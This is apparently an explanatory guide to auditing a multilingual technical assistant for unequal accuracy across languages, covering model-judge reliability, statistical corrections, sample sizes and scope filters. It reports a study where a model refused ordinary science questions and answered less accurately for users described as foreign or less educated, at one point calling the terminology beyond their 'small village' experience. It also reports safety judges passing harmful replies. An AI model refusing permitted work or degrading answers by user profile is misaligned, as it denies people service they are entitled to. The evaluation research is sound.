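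A *model judge* is given the question, the key and the answer, and grades the answer. It is cheap and can process all four languages, so researchers often use one without checking it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human grades or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight papers had no direct check of the judge, and three of these graded text in low-resource languages. According to the survey, judges can also ignore the answer key and rely on what they learned in training. At the pump maker, such a judge might reject the correct torque because another figure seems more plausible.

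### What happened when governments compared graders

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with human graders in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The researchers worked for AI safety institutes and similar public bodies in eight countries and the European Union. They gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts per language to test whether the models would help with crimes, violate privacy or copyright, or disregard their instructions when prompted to. A third model and human graders then decided whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

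The judge and the humans disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed in at most 5% of cases. The amount of digital text in a language was therefore a poor guide to how often the judge would agree with the humans.

These rates seem to mix two kinds of disagreement. The French team reports that the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed about refusals in 8% of the cases from two of the three prompt collections. The Japanese team gives separate counts for 400 prompts.

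| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Number of these that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Number of these that the judge recognised | 67 | 150 |

The judge never rejected a reply that the humans accepted, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. It rated 90% of Model 1's replies acceptable, while the humans accepted 80%.

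The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because its detail seemed to encourage the test.

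The judge's errors on refusals varied with the language. In Farsi, replies that refuse often begin with an explanation, and the judge usually missed the refusal unless it came at the start. In Swahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than the humans did. An auditor who relied on such a judge could find a gap in refusals between Farsi and Swahili that came entirely from the grading.

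Some of the judge's mistakes could easily recur with technical answers. In Korean, it did not recognise "4ever" as a match for the password "F0r3v3r", so it might also miss that "25 Nm" and "25 N·m" are the same torque. In Malay, it overlooked invented details, including a nonexistent button called "Bocor" (leak). A pump technician could waste a lot of time looking for such a button.

The human grades were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. French and English graders sometimes reached different verdicts on replies with similar content. Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader. The Japanese graders could see which model had written a reply and what the judge had decided, which may have biased them towards the judge's verdict. Their true rate of disagreement with the judge could therefore be even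 higher. Vij and colleagues recommend hiding this information in future.

Checking a torque value against an answer key is easier than deciding whether a reply encourages a crime, so a judge should do better on the pump maker's short answers. The pump maker's long repair instructions are more like the prompts in this exercise, because the judge has to weigh warnings against the rest of the reply.

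### Do judges treat all languages alike?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same material in up to 25 languages and measured how consistent their verdicts were. They used *kappa*, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It averaged about 0.3 and was particularly low in low-resource languages. These low scores make the disagreement look worse than it is, because every answer in the study was a correct reference answer. On one question-answering test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, so its verdicts in any two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 means that they actually matched about 96% of the time.

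The acceptance rates are more useful to an auditor. On mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct solutions, while Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, accepted 56%. The study included no wrong answers, so it can't show how often the judges would accept them.

Newer judges can agree closely, even in Swahili. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three judges, compared in pairs, gave the same verdict on 97.5% to 98.7% of short answers in Swahili and 92.8% to 96.4% in English. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them doesn't replace a comparison with people.

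*M-GATE* (2026) makes that comparison with three judges and three human graders. Agreement between the two panels was no weaker in low-resource languages than in others. The average difference between their scores was zero in the low-resource languages and about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the other groups. The researchers point out that a constant difference doesn't affect the ranking of models. A difference that varies by language, however, does affect the gap between languages. Judges that grade translations agree with humans less evenly across languages. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports correlations with native speakers above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, but only moderate agreement in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian.

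Which answers a judge favours is also hard to predict. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), eight evaluators scored texts with the same meaning in several languages. The prompted judges gave their highest scores to Hindi and Hebrew, and some of their lowest to Italian, French and Spanish. If an assistant's answers were better in Spanish than in Hindi, a judge with this tendency would understate the gap. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) asked four judges to pick the better answer in each of 419 pairs. When the pairs were in Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, the judges reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the choices they had made in English. Yet they showed no general preference for English. When they compared an answer with its translation, they mostly declared a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often.

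The medical test *HealMed* includes scores that look equal across languages only because of the judge. Medical experts and a model judge graded the same 45 answers in each of three languages, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Language | Experts | Model judge | Scores within one point of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% |

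The model judge scored the answers about equally in all three languages, while the experts rated the Japanese answers 0.84 points above the Thai ones. The experts may have differed in strictness, since each language would have needed its own graders, and 45 answers is a small sample. Even so, an auditor using only the model judge would have had no reason to look further.

Using several judges, or the same judge several times, does not reliably solve the problem. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that voting across versions of the same item in different languages gave unstable results and did substantially worse than a single judge on two tests. Repeated votes in one language made little difference.

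### How a judge creates a false gap, and how to correct it

Suppose the pump maker's assistant is right 80% of the time in both English and Swahili. The judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers in both languages, but it is weaker in Swahili and rejects more of the right answers in that language.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 98% | 90% |
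| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 79.4% | 73.0% |

The judge's figure counts every answer it accepts, right or wrong. The figure is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.794 in English and 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.730 in Swahili. This produces a gap of 6.4 percentage points, even though true accuracy is 80% in both languages.

A judge that is more lenient in one language can also hide a real gap. If true accuracy were 85% in English and 75% in Swahili, and the judge accepted 98% of right answers in both languages but about 5% of wrong answers in English and 40% in Swahili, measured accuracy would be 84.1% in English and 83.5% in Swahili.

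The auditor can correct the figures by working backwards. Let p be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, a the share of right answers it accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true accuracy is then

(p − b) / (a − b)

For Swahili, this gives (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests.

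To find a and b, people have to grade a sample of the answers the judge graded in every language. If the auditor measured a and b only in English and used them for Swahili too, the corrected Swahili accuracy would be (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 73.1%. The false gap would grow from 6.4 to 6.9 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of this going badly wrong in a comparison of two models, and the arithmetic is the same for two languages. On a set of biology questions, one model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other. A judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared values of a and b put it 33 points behind. Using separate values for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge's verdicts barely distinguished the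 more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones, so a − b was close to zero, and dividing by it magnified every error.

Another correction avoids this problem by using subtraction. The auditor finds the average difference between the judge's grades and the human grades in the sample, and subtracts it from the judge's score on the full test. If the judge accepts 73% of the Swahili sample and people accept 80%, the difference is −7 points, and a test score of 73% becomes 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the corrected score's uncertainty. Subtraction requires a human-graded sample with about the same share of right answers as the full test, as a random sample would have. Lee and colleagues show that their formula works without this condition, provided that a and b are the same in the sample and the full test.

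The human-graded sample has to be fairly large. For the formula with division, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/r + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/w ) / (a − b)

where θ is the corrected accuracy, n is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and r and w are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human-graded sample. The next table uses the Swahili figures above and a separate random sample of 200 answers, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong.

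| How the auditor estimates Swahili accuracy | Margin with 400 judged answers | Margin with 10,000 judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Judge, corrected by division | ±6.9 points | ±4.8 points |
| Judge, corrected by subtraction | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 points |

With 400 questions, the auditor would get a more precise result by ignoring the judge and using the 200 human grades alone. The judge becomes worthwhile only when there are thousands of answers, such as those in a usage log, and only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbots, and none would have improved on human grading alone, however many answers it judged, though GPT-4.1-mini would have done so on an easier test.

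The pump maker should therefore have people grade every answer in its main test. At a minute per answer, grading 400 Swahili answers takes less than seven hours.

### Calculating the gap from 400 questions

Suppose bilingual graders have marked the answers to 400 parallel questions in English and Swahili. These counts are invented.

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
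| **Right in English** | 292 | 44 | 336 |
| **Wrong in English** | 20 | 44 | 64 |
| **Total** | 312 | 88 | 400 |

Accuracy is 336/400 (84%) in English and 312/400 (78%) in Swahili, a gap of 6 points. The assistant answered 44 questions correctly only in English and 20 only in Swahili. These 64 questions account for the whole gap, since (44 − 20)/400 is 6%. The loss rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili, is 44/336, or 13.1%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 17%.

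Another 400 questions would have given a slightly different gap. The *standard error* estimates how much it would typically vary:

√( 44 + 20 − (44 − 20)²/400 ) / 400 = √62.56 / 400 = 0.0198

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 6 ± 3.9 points, or about 2 to 10 points. An auditor who treated the answers as two unrelated sets would get a wider interval, from 0.6 to 11.4 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard question tends to be hard in both languages, and comparing each question with its own translation removes that variation.

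McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether chance could explain the gap. If language made no difference, each of the 64 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, so the expected split is 32 to 32. The test statistic is

(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 576 / 64 = 9.0

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 44 to 20 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to which questions the auditor picked. The test doesn't show whether a 6-point gap matters, which depends on the standard the company set beforehand.

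### How many questions to ask

The number of questions needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to be able to detect (g) and on the share of questions with different results in the two languages (d). For an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the 5% level, the number is approximately

7.85 × d / g²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to the 80% chance. In the example, d is 64/400, or 16%. To detect a gap of 5 points, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 500 questions. With only 400, the chance of detecting it falls to about 71%. A gap of 10 points takes about 125 questions, but a gap of 2 points takes more than 3,000. If the auditor used different questions in each language, detecting a drop from 84% to 79% would take about 940 questions per language.

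The company won't know d in advance, but it can get a rough estimate from a small pilot of perhaps 100 questions.

An auditor may ask each question several times because an assistant's answers can vary. Five runs of 400 questions produce 2,000 answers per language, but there are still only 400 independent questions. Treating the answers as 2,000 independent questions could make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. For each question, the auditor should subtract the share of right answers in Swahili from the share in English, then calculate the interval from those 400 differences.

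Repeating the English run also shows how much of the loss rate occurs without a change of language. Suppose the assistant answers 336 questions correctly in English, then gets 12 of them wrong when the auditor asks them again in English. That is a loss rate of 3.6%, so only the remaining 9.5 percentage points of the 13.1% loss rate can be due to Swahili.

Questions from the same document are not fully independent either. If the search can't match Swahili questions to the page on the HV-40 seal, the assistant may fail every question about that page. With m questions from each document, the uncertainty grows by a factor of

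√( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a document, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 400 questions come from 80 pages, five from each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is √1.8, or 1.34, and the interval for the gap widens from about 2 to 10 points to about 1 to 11. The auditor can avoid most of this by writing one question per page.

If that isn't possible, a computer can estimate the interval by *bootstrapping*. It draws 80 pages at random from the 80, allowing repeats, calculates the gap for the questions on those pages, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these gaps. Every draw must keep the English and Swahili results for each question together, as Fiedler advises for pairs when comparing models.

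### Testing many languages at once

Each additional language adds another chance of a false alarm. The pump maker compares Spanish, Arabic and Swahili with English. If there were no real gaps and the three tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. For a city that tests 20 languages against English, it would be 64%. The true figures are usually somewhat lower, because all the comparisons share the same English answers.

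A method by the statistician Sture Holm keeps the overall risk of finding a gap where none exists to at most 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no gap) from smallest to largest. With three languages, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for Swahili, 0.03 for Arabic and 0.04 for Spanish. Swahili passes because 0.004 is below 0.017. Arabic fails because 0.03 is above 0.025, so Spanish also fails, even though 0.04 is below 0.05. The company should still report all three gaps with their intervals, because a failed test doesn't rule out a gap.

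Chance also makes the lowest-scoring language look worse than it is. If an assistant were exactly 80% accurate in 20 languages and its errors were independent, a test with 400 questions in each language would typically produce a lowest score of about 76% and a highest of about 84%. The auditor should retest the lowest-scoring language with new questions before reporting how far behind it is.

### Why "no significant gap" does not mean equal

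Suppose the auditor had asked only 100 questions and found a quarter of each count: 73 right in both languages, 11 only in English, 5 only in Swahili and 11 in neither. The gap is still 6 points, but the interval now runs from about −2 to 14 points, and McNemar's test gives 2.25, well below 3.84. A company that wanted to report no significant difference could therefore run a small test and do so truthfully, even though the data are compatible with a gap of 14 points.

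To support a claim of equal service, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would regard as unimportant. It can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin in both directions. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

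For example, suppose the assistant answers 320 of the 400 questions correctly in both English and Spanish, 16 only in English, 12 only in Spanish and 52 in neither. The gap is 1 point, and the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points. The company can claim equivalence if its margin is 4 points but not if it is 3, even though the gap is small and far from statistically significant. The company therefore has to set the margin before it sees the results and, as with the minimum accuracy, base it on the harm that wrong answers could do.

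Equivalence tests also need more questions than many audits have. If 16% of the questions have different results in English and Swahili and the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 550 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points, and about 1,500 for the same chance of showing that it is below 3 points.

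## Whether a technical-only scope removes the unfairness

The pump maker's assistant has a filter that blocks non-technical questions, and the company might argue that this makes a fairness audit unnecessary. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. Unfair answers come from questions about people and society, where a model can repeat a stereotype or take a political side.
2. A scope filter removes those questions.
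3. Technical facts are the same in every language, so the remaining questions have the same right answer for everyone.
4. The assistant therefore treats all its users alike.

Some of the evidence supports the idea that a technical-only scope removes the unfairness. Singh and colleagues found very few culturally sensitive questions in the scientific and technical subjects of MMLU, and the differences in tone that Anthropic measured between languages came from subjective tasks. A stereotype is also unlikely to affect the answer to a question about the torque for a seal.

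A technical-only scope reduces only one of two kinds of unfairness. Excluding questions about people and society reduces biased content, such as an answer that describes an ethnic group as dishonest. It does not reduce unequal quality of service, where one group of users gets more wrong answers, refusals or missing warnings than another, because it does not improve the technical answers. If the assistant gives a Swahili-speaking technician a torque of 40 N·m instead of 25, the technician can crack the seal even though the answer contains no opinion about Swahili speakers.

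An assistant limited to technical topics still has to understand questions in the user's language and usually has to reply in it, even though technical facts are mostly the same everywhere. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared the reading comprehension of three leading models with that of people in 12 languages. The models came close to human accuracy in only two of the 36 combinations of model and language, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. Both languages had consistently better results than English, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences between languages.

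### Evidence from programming

Programming is a good test of the argument because the questions are technical and a computer can check each program the same way by running it, whatever language the request was in. Grading therefore can't be stricter in one language than in another.

*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo et al., 2026) tested models on 756 problems from AtCoder and 100 from LeetCode, two programming contest sites, and on 288 tasks from BigCodeBench, a more practical test. Every problem appeared in English, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers corrected a machine translation where there was no official version. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test case, and the study used the median of five runs.

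For each model and difficulty level, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the three languages. The median difference was 3.6 to 6.6 percentage points for open models, depending on the set of problems, and 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed ones. The open models were Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The closed ones were GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, although DeepSeek has published its model's parameters. These figures exclude GitHub Copilot, which the researchers also tested.

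Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst of three languages, because that gap can never be negative. This matters most on LeetCode, where the easy level had only 16 problems and the hard level 32. The 15.6-point figure corresponds to five hard problems. The averages below are steadier because they combine the levels, weighting the median results for each level by its number of problems.

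| Model | AtCoder: English | AtCoder: Japanese | AtCoder: Chinese | LeetCode: English | LeetCode: Japanese | LeetCode: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 75% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 82% | 76% | 79% | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 81% | 81% | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53% | 38% | 49% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 27% | 38% | 29% | 37% |

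On AtCoder, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did almost equally well in all three languages, which fits the argument for a technical scope. The results for o3-mini are harder to reconcile with it. Japanese was the model's best language on AtCoder, 8 points ahead of English, but its worst on LeetCode, 14 points behind English.

A likely reason is that AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, while LeetCode publishes in English and Chinese. Tokumasu and colleagues found that models tended to do better in a site's official languages, and suggest the training text contained more material about the site in those languages, possibly including solutions. The pump maker is in a similar position, because far more has probably been written in English than in Arabic about how to replace a seal, even though the correct torque is the same in both languages.

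The gap also changed with the programming language. On AtCoder, o3-mini scored higher in Japanese when asked for Python programs, but about 2 points lower when asked for C++. A small gap on one kind of technical task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on another.

One of the largest gaps probably had little to do with language. GPT-4o solved 57% of BigCodeBench tasks in Japanese but only 29% in English, yet it solved 59% when given English versions it had translated from the Japanese. The wording or format of the original English seems to have caused the low score.

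Tokumasu and colleagues also used DeepL to translate the AtCoder problems into Thai, Slovak, Finnish, Bulgarian and Norwegian, without having speakers check the results. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 18% in Bulgarian, compared with 76% in English. DeepSeek received the same Bulgarian text and solved 80% of the problems, as many as in English, so poor translation alone does not explain the gap. The failure was specific to GPT-4o, which may have misunderstood the problems or given its answers in a form that the tests could not run. DeepSeek did less well in Thai, solving 69%.

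In another study, models often did better with requests in a language other than English. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 230 Python tasks and 230 Java tasks, with ten attempts at each. Native speakers corrected the translations into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. In Python, all three models did best with Chinese requests, passing 30% to 31% of the tests, compared with 23% to 27% for English.

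Claude's pass rate in Python was about 25% for both English and Hindi requests, so it evidently understood Hindi. In Java, though, its pass rate fell from 37.1% with English requests to 17.9% with Hindi ones. Much of that gap seems to come from code that would not compile, since only 34% of the Java programs written from Hindi requests compiled, compared with 49% for English. Afrin and colleagues kept each function's name and inputs in English in every version, which may have made the gaps smaller than they would be for requests entirely in Hindi.

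Users need explanations they can read as well as programs that work. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) read 12,500 comments that five small open models wrote to explain code in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese, and classified the errors. Language errors were up to 15.1 times as common in the other languages as in English, while errors of meaning increased only moderately. Tests that only run the program would miss all of these errors. The pump maker's users read instructions, not code, so this result may be more relevant to them than the pass rates.

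Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's published multiple-choice scores suggest that gaps have since narrowed. The studies still refute the general claim, because results were unequal across languages even when the subject was purely technical.

### What the model knows about the user

A scope filter screens the question, but the model's answer can also depend on what it has been told about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of an imaginary user before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country. They gave the questions, all multiple-choice and in English, to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B.

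On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for users described as having little education than when it had no description of the user. Llama's accuracy fell for those who were also described as non-native speakers, though the evidence for this was weaker, and GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance. A separate set of descriptions combined education with a country (the United States, Iran or China). All three models were significantly less accurate on the science questions when these descriptions gave the user little education. When the user was highly educated, country made no significant difference for GPT-4 or Llama, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

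Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was described as foreign and having little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. In one refusal, it called the terminology technical and "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Other refusals concerned nuclear power and anatomy. A filter that admits only technical questions would have let many of these questions through, and the model would still have refused to answer them.

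All three models in this experiment are long out of date, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. A language model also wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects.

A much shorter description had a similar effect in *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024). When the instructions included a label for whether the user was a native English speaker, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet model of the time on questions with one right answer was 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, accuracy was 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers, so the drop was caused by the label rather than the way people wrote. In some cases, Sonnet had responded to the label by answering in Spanish,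 French or Indonesian. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

The pump maker's system might add similar details to every question, such as the customer's country, job title or preferred language. The auditor can check whether these details affect the answers by asking the same technical questions with the real profile, with a different profile and with none. If accuracy or refusals change, the company should find out which detail causes the change and whether the assistant needs it.

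### Users who switch to English

Some technicians will write in English because the assistant works poorly in their own language. Whether this gives them equal service depends on how well the assistant handles their English and how well they understand its replies.

For non-native speakers with good English, the loss in accuracy seems small. Reusens and colleagues collected over 12,000 prompts from 124 people around the world, most of whom rated their English as advanced. When GPT-4o wasn't told whether the writer was a native speaker, it correctly answered 94% of native speakers' questions and 93% of non-native speakers' questions, among questions with one right answer.

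Accuracy may fall much more for beginners in English. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used a program to rewrite test questions in beginner's English, imitating speakers of eight languages. GPT-5.2's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 85.7% to 73.7% for imitated French speakers, the smallest drop, and to 68.8% for imitated Arabic speakers, the largest. On school mathematics problems, the four models they tested lost roughly 19 to 22 points. Typing errors lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score less, to 80.8% at the highest error rate.

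These losses are probably larger than real beginners would experience, because rewriting a question in very simple English can remove information needed to answer it. On the knowledge test, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 15 points and a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters lost 13. A stronger model should be better at working out what clumsy English means, so the similar losses suggest that some questions were missing necessary details, which would make them unanswerable for any model. A test with questions written by real beginners would show whether the losses are too large.

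Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested which features of non-native English affect the quality of a model's replies. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models and had another model score the replies from 1 to 5. They also rated each request from 1 to 4 on features such as vocabulary and organisation. A one-point improvement in a feature raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but requests with poor vocabulary or organisation tended to get replies with the same weakness. All the tasks involved writing, such as drafting or editing, so the effect could be smaller for a technical question, such as one about torque.

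The user also has to understand an answer in English. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 beginners at an American university short descriptions of programming tasks and asked them to predict the correct output. Those who had grown up without English succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 82% for those who had grown up with English and another language and 88% for those who had grown up with only English. The researchers found no such difference when the students read the program code itself. The sample was small, but the result fits both sides of the argument, because speakers of different languages use the same code but need it explained in different languages.

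The audit should compare accuracy in Swahili with accuracy in the English that Swahili speakers write. Suppose the pump maker's assistant is right 90% of the time for polished English questions, 82% for Swahili ones and 84% for questions that Swahili-speaking technicians write in English. Switching to English then raises the accuracy they get by 2 percentage points, not 8, and some of them will misread the reply.

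### How much a technical scope helps

Limiting the assistant to technical subjects has advantages. Numbers, units and part names often look the same in every language, which helps the word search. The limit also removes most questions whose answers differ between cultures. An auditor can check a torque value or a part number more reliably than an explanation of a political dispute.

The blog post *Multilingual RAG* describes a small test on technical manuals that had an encouraging result. The test used 1,730 documents made from the documentation for the database program PostgreSQL, each with an English and a Japanese version. The search returned the correct document first for 87% of the questions and made the same mistakes whether it was searching the English or the Japanese versions.

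All the questions in the post's test were in English, so it measured the effect of the documents' language, not the user's. Each search was also limited to one language, which avoided the difficulty of ranking English and Japanese pages against each other. The test is therefore too narrow to support the post's conclusion that one system can serve users across languages without extra complexity. For the pump maker, the result is a reason to expect that an English question can find a Spanish page, but it is not evidence about a question in Swahili.

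An invented comparison shows how much a technical scope might improve the figures. Suppose that an assistant without a scope filter has the following accuracy:

| | English | Swahili | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 30/15 = 2.0 |
| Technical questions | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 18/10 = 1.8 |

If the company blocks general questions, Swahili speakers get 80 more wrong answers than English speakers per 1,000 technical questions, compared with 150 more per 1,000 general questions. A Swahili speaker is still 1.8 times as likely as an English speaker to get a wrong answer. The remaining errors may also be more serious than errors about the history of pumps, because a wrong torque value can damage a pump.

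The filter also leaves accuracy on technical questions unchanged, at 90% in English and 82% in Swahili. If half of all questions used to be general, overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90% in English and from 76% to 82% in Swahili, because the harder general questions are no longer counted. A company that compares overall accuracy before and after the filter could mistake this for better service in Swahili, so it should compare accuracy on technical questions only.

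### Testing the filter itself

The comparison above assumes that the filter works equally well in every language, but it may wrongly reject more technical questions in Swahili than in English. Published figures on how often this happens in different languages are hard to find, so the operator has to measure it.

The company first has to write down what is in scope, since two people can disagree about whether a question on pump prices is technical. Speakers of each language then prepare parallel questions, both in and out of scope, including some that are easy to misjudge.

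| Question | Correct decision | Why the filter might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which seal fits the HV-40? | Accept | It may not recognise the technical words in Swahili or Arabic |
| The pump at our clinic is so loud that patients complain. How do I make it quieter? | Accept | The question mentions people and a medical setting |
| And for the HV-45? (after a question about the HV-40's seal) | Accept | The message has no technical meaning without the one before it |
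| Which party has the best plan for our water supply? | Reject | The question sounds as if it could be about pumps |

The auditor should send these questions through the whole system, including language detection. For each language, the auditor needs both the share of technical questions that the filter rejects and the share of non-technical questions that it accepts. A filter that accepts every question in Arabic has no wrongful rejections, but it also doesn't protect Arabic speakers from the biased content it was meant to prevent.

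Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 4 of 400 technical questions in English and 32 of the same 400 in Swahili, with 3 rejected in both languages. The error rates are 1% and 8%. One question was rejected only in English and 29 only in Swahili, so the 95% interval for the 7-point difference is about 4 to 10 points.

Such a difference could undo most of what the company gained by limiting the scope. Assuming the assistant would have answered the rejected questions as accurately as the others, 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%, of technical questions get a correct answer in English, compared with 0.92 × 82%, or 75.4%, in Swahili. The gap is 13.7 points, almost as wide as the 15 points for general questions, and Swahili speakers are 2.3 times as likely as English speakers not to get a correct answer. To check the assumption about rejected questions, the auditor can switch off the filter and ask them again.

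The company should also check a sample of real messages from its log. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 Swahili messages, of which the filter rejected 150. A Swahili speaker reads them all and finds that 60 of the rejected messages and 800 of the accepted ones were technical. The filter wrongly rejected 60 of 860 technical questions, or 7%. Reading only the rejected messages would show that 40% of the rejections were wrong, but not how often the filter rejects technical questions. The speaker should also look at what each person did next, because some technicians may have got the right torque only by asking again in English, their second language.

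## Choosing a remedy and checking that it holds

An operator who knows which stage fails in which language can repair that stage instead of replacing the whole assistant. Every repair takes resources and can cause new errors.

| Failure found by the audit | Remedy to try first | Main cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right English page | Search with an English translation of the question as well | A translation and a second search per question | A mistranslation brings in wrong pages |
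| The search favours pages in one language | Reserve places for each language, or change the embedding model | New tests in every language | Fewer places for the English manual |
| The model has the right page but answers wrongly | A stronger model, or translated passages | Money and time per question | A translation drops or alters a figure |
| Part names are wrong or unclear | A glossary | Working hours of speakers who know pumps | Outdated entries |
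| Users can't read the source | Translate the manual | The highest, and permanent | Outdated pages |
| The filter rejects technical questions | Add examples in that language to the filter | Speakers' time | More non-technical questions get through |
| The assistant invents figures or omits warnings | Fixed warning texts and handover to a person | Staff time | Longer waits in some languages |

Retraining the reranker is a low priority, since the LAURA method improved answers by only 1 to 2 points.

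### Translating the question and the answer

In the simplest pipeline, software translates the Swahili question into English, the assistant searches and answers in English, and the software translates the answer back. The search, the filters and the model all work in their strongest language, but they depend on the first translation. *SoT* (2025), a study of multilingual reasoning, found that translation errors accumulate and pass to later steps. For example, a user might ask "¿Cómo armo la bomba?" to find out how to assemble a pump. If the software translates this as "How do I build the bomb?", the safety filter will block the question.

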